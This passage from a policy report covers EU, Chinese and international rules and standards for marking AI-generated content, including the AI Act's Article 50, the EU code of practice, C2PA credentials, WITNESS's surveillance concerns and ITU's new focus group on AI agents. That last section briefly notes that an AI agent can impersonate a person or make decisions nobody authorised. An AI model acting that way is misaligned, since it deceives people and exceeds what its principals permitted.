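The timeline is for regulators but does not distinguish laws from dead bills, though it can reasonably include things that have ended. Of the fifteen entries, only the Chinese measures legally required companies to label AI-generated content at the time.

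The paper also omits a good example of the link between law and standards that it recommends. In March 2025 China issued much more detailed rules, due to take effect that September, which require both visible labels and marks in a file's metadata. A compulsory national standard accompanied them. The paper's timeline stops at 2024, and its separate list of national laws includes only an earlier Chinese regulation. The paper also describes Canada's online harms bill as a proposal, though the bill had died in January 2025.

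The paper's evidence also contains some slips. The paper says the World Economic Forum ranks misinformation as the world's top risk, but its own chart from the same report puts misinformation fourth, behind armed conflict, extreme weather and economic confrontation. The Forum ranks it first over a two-year horizon. The paper also gives the cost of a deepfake fraud in Hong Kong as $39 million, which seems to be in Australian dollars; in US dollars it was about $25 million. These slips don't undermine the case for standards, but a government should check the paper's facts before relying on them.

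### The Seoul summit

*Underscoring the power of standards in AI governance*, in the trade publication Security World Market, presented the two papers as groundwork for the International AI Standards Summit, which ISO, IEC and ITU held in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. ANSI's *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024) reports that the three organisations announced the summit on World Standards Day in October 2024. The UN had adopted the Compact about three weeks earlier. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) refers to standards that "uphold reliability, sustainability, and human rights", which is nearly the wording of paragraph 58 of the Compact. The summit therefore looks more like a direct response to the Compact than AMAS does.

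More than 300 people from 65 countries were due to attend. The three organisations issued the Seoul Statement on the first morning, so they had evidently settled the text before the discussions began. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), a document for the group that advises ITU on its standards work, calls the statement the summit's main outcome.

ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025) lists four commitments. The organisations promised to take account of AI's social effects when they write standards, and to better understand how standards and human rights affect each other. The other two concern wider participation in standards work and help for countries that lack expertise in AI. None of the four is specifically about authenticity or sets a deadline for a standard on watermarks or provenance. The human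 rights commitment could still be relevant to whether provenance records should identify users, which the G7's code does not require.

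## 2026: binding EU duties and the search for standards to meet them

Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Unlike the Hiroshima code and the Global Digital Compact, it carries fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies therefore need marks that a regulator will accept, but standards bodies have finished only some of the standards that would help.

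### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that put generative AI systems on the market, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect that AI generated or manipulated the content. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, taking account of the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

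Those four words are vague on their own. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the voluntary EU code that accompanies the law, explain them roughly as follows:

- **Effective:** people can get the results of a detection tool and understand them.
- **Interoperable:** detection works across different systems, whichever marking technique the provider chose.
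- **Robust:** the marks survive compression, cropping, screenshots and deliberate attacks.
- **Reliable:** the detector correctly distinguishes the provider's AI content from other content.

The code sets no maximum error rate. A detector that wrongly flagged even 1 per cent of genuine photographs would flag 10,000 in every million. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may use their own to test their marks, though regulators can review the results. Speakers at ITU's 2024 workshop had already pointed out the lack of benchmarks.

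Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work. They must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The disclosure must be visible or audible by the time people first encounter the content. For an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, the disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil it. Uses that the law authorises for investigating crime are exempt.

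Text is also exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A newspaper therefore doesn't have to label an AI-written article that its editor has checked, but it does have to label a deepfake photograph printed beside it.

Providers have an exception for tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's material. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) says the boundary is unclear. Removing a blemish from a portrait probably counts as standard editing, but a program that enlarges a blurred photograph may add details the camera never recorded.

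The Act covers foreign companies that offer AI systems in the EU, and open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). People using AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers, so a teenager who makes a deepfake as a private joke has no duty to label it under Article 50. The company that supplied the generator still has to mark its output.

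The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2), while providers of newer systems had to comply immediately (Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026)). The Slovenian regulator's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* explains that the delay did not cover the other transparency duties. For four months, a company could therefore be required to label a deepfake even if the generator's provider was not yet required to mark it. Both duties have applied in full since 2 December.

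### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published the code in June 2026, after independent experts had drafted it with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, later judged it adequate. Signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance, although signing isn't conclusive proof of it. The Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) states that enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that don't sign have to convince national authorities that their own methods are good enough.

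Bontcheva and colleagues concluded that in most cases no single technique could yet pass all four tests. Providers that sign must therefore mark most images, audio, video and text in formats such as PDF with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The watermark is a backup in case someone removes the metadata. A company may use a single technique if it can prove that the technique works at least as well as the two together.

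Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text under 200 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) doesn't need even a watermark, because a watermark in so little text is unreliable. For longer plain text, companies may limit the detector to verified experts such as journalists and researchers.

Signatories must also offer a free way to detect their marks. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but not regulators, fact-checkers or researchers. Signatories promise to keep existing metadata when someone feeds a marked file into their system, and to forbid users from deliberately stripping it. The code only encourages them to preserve metadata on any social network or search engine they run, which is a weakness, since many people will encounter the content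 there.

Interoperability is the least settled part. Signatories must use established standards for metadata immediately, but for watermarks Bontcheva and colleagues found no suitable standard. They gave signatories until 2 February 2027 to implement at least one of these solutions:

- a common method for sending a query to the right company's detector and interpreting the answer;
- a public "signpost" in the content that tells software which detector to use;
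- a shared detector run by a group of signatories, which others can join;
- another solution that works comparably well.

None of these requires companies to use the same watermark. A social network could still encounter twenty secret patterns from twenty companies, but it would know where to send each image. This is a sensible compromise because the patterns can stay secret. However, a public marker showing where to send an image is easier to attack than a secret pattern, because anyone who can read it knows what to remove.

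The deadline is less than two months away, which leaves very little time to develop a formal international standard. Companies will probably have to agree on an approach among themselves, which ISO or ITU may standardise later. In the code's recitals, Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that international and European standards bodies still have work to do before open standards exist. Experts interviewed for Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) warned that the lack of common standards could undermine enforcement.

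As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image-generation company Black Forest Labs signed as providers. Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, signed both sections. The deployers are more varied and include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek news sites.

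Midjourney and xAI, which both offer image generators, are not on the list. Adobe is not on it either, although one of its employees helps lead AMAS's technical work. Adobe already attaches Content Credentials to images from its own generator, so its absence does not mean it opposes marking. However, a company can evidently be prominent in AMAS without accepting the EU's preferred way to comply.

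### Marking one image

Suppose a Spanish travel company asks a commercial image generator for a photograph of Benidorm's main beach in August, almost empty. The generator's provider has signed the code, so it must attach metadata recording that AI made the image, add the time, and digitally sign both. It must also embed a watermark and offer a detector.

The travel company has duties too. The image shows an existing place and could pass for a real photograph, so it is a deepfake under the Act even though it shows nobody's face. The company has to label it visibly, for example with the EU's free "AI" icon in the top right corner. An image of a dragon flying over the beach would probably not need the label, because physically impossible scenes fall outside the definition, according to DLA Piper. The provider would still have to add the hidden marks.

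If somebody takes a screenshot, crops out the icon and posts the result, the signed metadata is lost but the watermark may survive. A journalist who doubts the picture then has to find the right detector. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each AI provider's system in turn. The interoperability deadline is meant to end the need for these separate uploads.

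The map of standards that AMAS published in 2025 could help the provider with some of this:

| What the image needs | Relevant standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | C2PA's Content Credentials | Published and in use |
| Signed metadata | ISO 22144, the ISO version of Content Credentials | In preparation in 2025 |
| Signed metadata | JPEG Trust, part 1 | Published by ISO and IEC in 2025 |
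| A watermark that others can detect | No common format on the 2025 map | The code allows companies to use their own |
| A way to find the right detector | No evident standard on the 2025 map | Signatories need a solution by 2 February 2027 |

For the first layer, the provider would probably choose C2PA's Content Credentials, which IPTC considers the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed metadata. JPEG Trust builds on C2PA's work, so the choice is narrower than the three rows suggest. For the second layer, the provider can buy a watermark or develop its own.

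### How standards enter EU law

Even a finished watermarking standard would not necessarily give companies a legal presumption that they comply with Article 50 of the AI Act. Article 40, as adopted in 2024, gives that presumption to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models that follow harmonised standards, but only for the requirements specific to them. Article 50 is in a separate chapter, so the presumption does not appear to cover it.

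Standards have a weaker role here. Article 50(2) refers to the state of the art "as may be reflected in relevant technical standards". A provider that uses Content Credentials can cite them as evidence that its metadata meets the state of the art, but a regulator can disagree. AMAS could help a regulator unfamiliar with the field learn which standards exist and how widely companies use them.

The EU has not given AMAS that job. The code does not name AMAS, ISO, ITU or even C2PA. Bontcheva and colleagues name standards in other areas, including a European one on accessibility, so drafting style alone does not explain the omission. They encourage signatories to support international and European standards bodies and industry consortia, which is close to what AMAS wants. The link between AMAS and Article 50 is therefore a shared aim.

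### AMAS's new papers and its map of laws

AMAS released two more papers in July 2026. Sala describes one as an updated technical paper and the other as a policy paper on generative AI laws in different regions, including where legal approaches "are beginning to converge". She also argued that media literacy should be a formal cornerstone of legislation on AI and deepfakes. That may be good advice, but it goes somewhat beyond technical standards.

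A separate project, Policy-as-Code, is an interactive map of national rules. Sala's *From deepfakes to digital trust* explains that students and early-career researchers in an AMAS programme created it. Users can click on a jurisdiction to see which rules would apply there to a piece of AI-generated content. The colours distinguish laws in force from drafts, voluntary standards and gaps. This improves on the timeline in AMAS's 2025 policy paper, which mixed laws with dead bills.

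The map's scores are less helpful. Policy-as-Code's *Methodology* scores each jurisdiction from 0 to 100 on how strict its regulation is. The number of laws counts for 25 per cent, their legal status for 35, their importance for 25 and the breadth of subjects for 15.

Suppose each component is scored out of 100. A country with many weak laws might score 100 for number, 50 for status, 50 for importance and 100 for breadth, for a total of 70. Another with one strong law might score 20, 100, 100 and 30, for a total of 69.5. The map would show them as almost equally strict, though a company would face very different duties in each.

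The project also sorts online platforms by size and assigns the full duties of the EU's Digital Services Act only to those with more than 100 million users. The Act's threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. If a platform with 60 million users in the EU relied on the project's categories, it could badly underestimate its obligations. The methodology dates from May 2026, before the EU published its code and changed the deadline for existing systems.

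The researchers eventually want to turn the map into a "compliance passport", a machine-readable record built on C2PA that would travel with content across borders. This would help a company publishing in thirty countries. But platforms or users could remove it like any other metadata, and someone would have to keep every country's rules up to date.

### Are the laws converging?

Governments seem to be converging on the idea that both people and software should be able to recognise AI content. China's compulsory rules on visible labels and metadata took effect almost a year before Article 50. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements. The World Federation of Advertisers' *How is regulation on AI use in marketing shaping up* (2025) also tracks draft rules in India and legislative developments in Vietnam.

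China and the EU have not converged on how to mark and label AI-generated content. China's national standard defines its own metadata field, which includes a code for the provider and a reference number for the item. Chinese rules encourage watermarks, while the EU code expects them in most cases. China also requires online platforms to look for the metadata and label what they find, whereas the EU code only encourages platforms to preserve it. In China, the company that generates the content often has to add the visible label, while Article 50 leaves this to the deployer.

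The provider of the Benidorm image could not assume that the same file would comply in both markets. It would need to add the Chinese field to the metadata and perhaps another visible label. A shared standard could accommodate both sets of requirements, and AMAS, with CAICT and C2PA among its participants, would be a reasonable place to discuss one. Full convergence is even less likely because the United States has no federal duty to mark AI content.

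### The risk of surveillance

A reference number could also let someone trace an image back to its maker. WITNESS, a human rights group that takes part in AMAS, published a report on this risk in Geneva on 8 July 2026. Jacobo Castellanos, the lead author, and his colleagues examined how governments or others could misuse Content Credentials to identify people and control what they publish. They consider journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers among those most at risk. About thirty experts reviewed the report.

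WITNESS set out seven scenarios and grouped the dangers into three pathways: misuse of regulation, capture of the system's architecture, and failures of implementation. A government could, for instance, require every video to carry its maker's name. Whoever controls the list of trusted signing certificates could exclude an independent newspaper, making its genuine footage look suspect. Or a camera app could record a protester's location without making this clear, and the police could end up with the information even if nobody had bad intentions.

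WITNESS still regards provenance systems as necessary, partly because people dismiss real footage of atrocities as fake. Mahsa Alimardani, its associate director, said that "authenticity infrastructure cannot become surveillance infrastructure." WITNESS called for red lines and governance mechanisms before the systems cause harm.

Under the EU code, providers should keep privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata unless it is strictly necessary or a user asks for it, and should preferably store it separately. Detection services must delete uploaded files. These measures work fairly well for AI generators, which can mark an image as synthetic without identifying who requested it. They do less for a journalist with a camera, whose footage may be more convincing if the credentials show who filmed it and where. C2PA is part of AMAS's management and WITNESS is a participant, so AMAS could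 bring the two together to discuss safeguards, though it has no power to make C2PA adopt them.

WITNESS held the event alongside the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which grew out of the Global Digital Compact. WITNESS welcomed the prominence the Dialogue gave to information integrity, but complained that only a limited set of civil society groups had a voice and that some major AI developers stayed away. In its view, governments, companies and civil society left Geneva without clear agreement or a path forward based on human rights.

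### ITU turns to AI agents

On 9 July, ITU launched a focus group on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Constantin (2026) reports in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* that the group will develop frameworks for keeping agents identifiable, accountable and under human control. An agent can impersonate a person or make a decision that nobody authorised. ITU usually gathers experts in a focus group before it starts work on a formal standard, so this group has a clearer route to an ITU standard than AMAS does.

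The two subjects overlap. If an agent sends a customer a video message that appears to come from a bank employee, the customer needs to know whether AI made the video and whether the bank authorised the agent. Content Credentials might help with the first question, but a valid signature on the video would not by itself show that the bank authorised the agent.

ITU's member states agreed at the Plenipotentiary Conference in November to support the development of international AI standards, as Gibson reported in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*. The focus group and AMAS could both cite the agreement as political backing, but it would not oblige any AI company to use the resulting standards.
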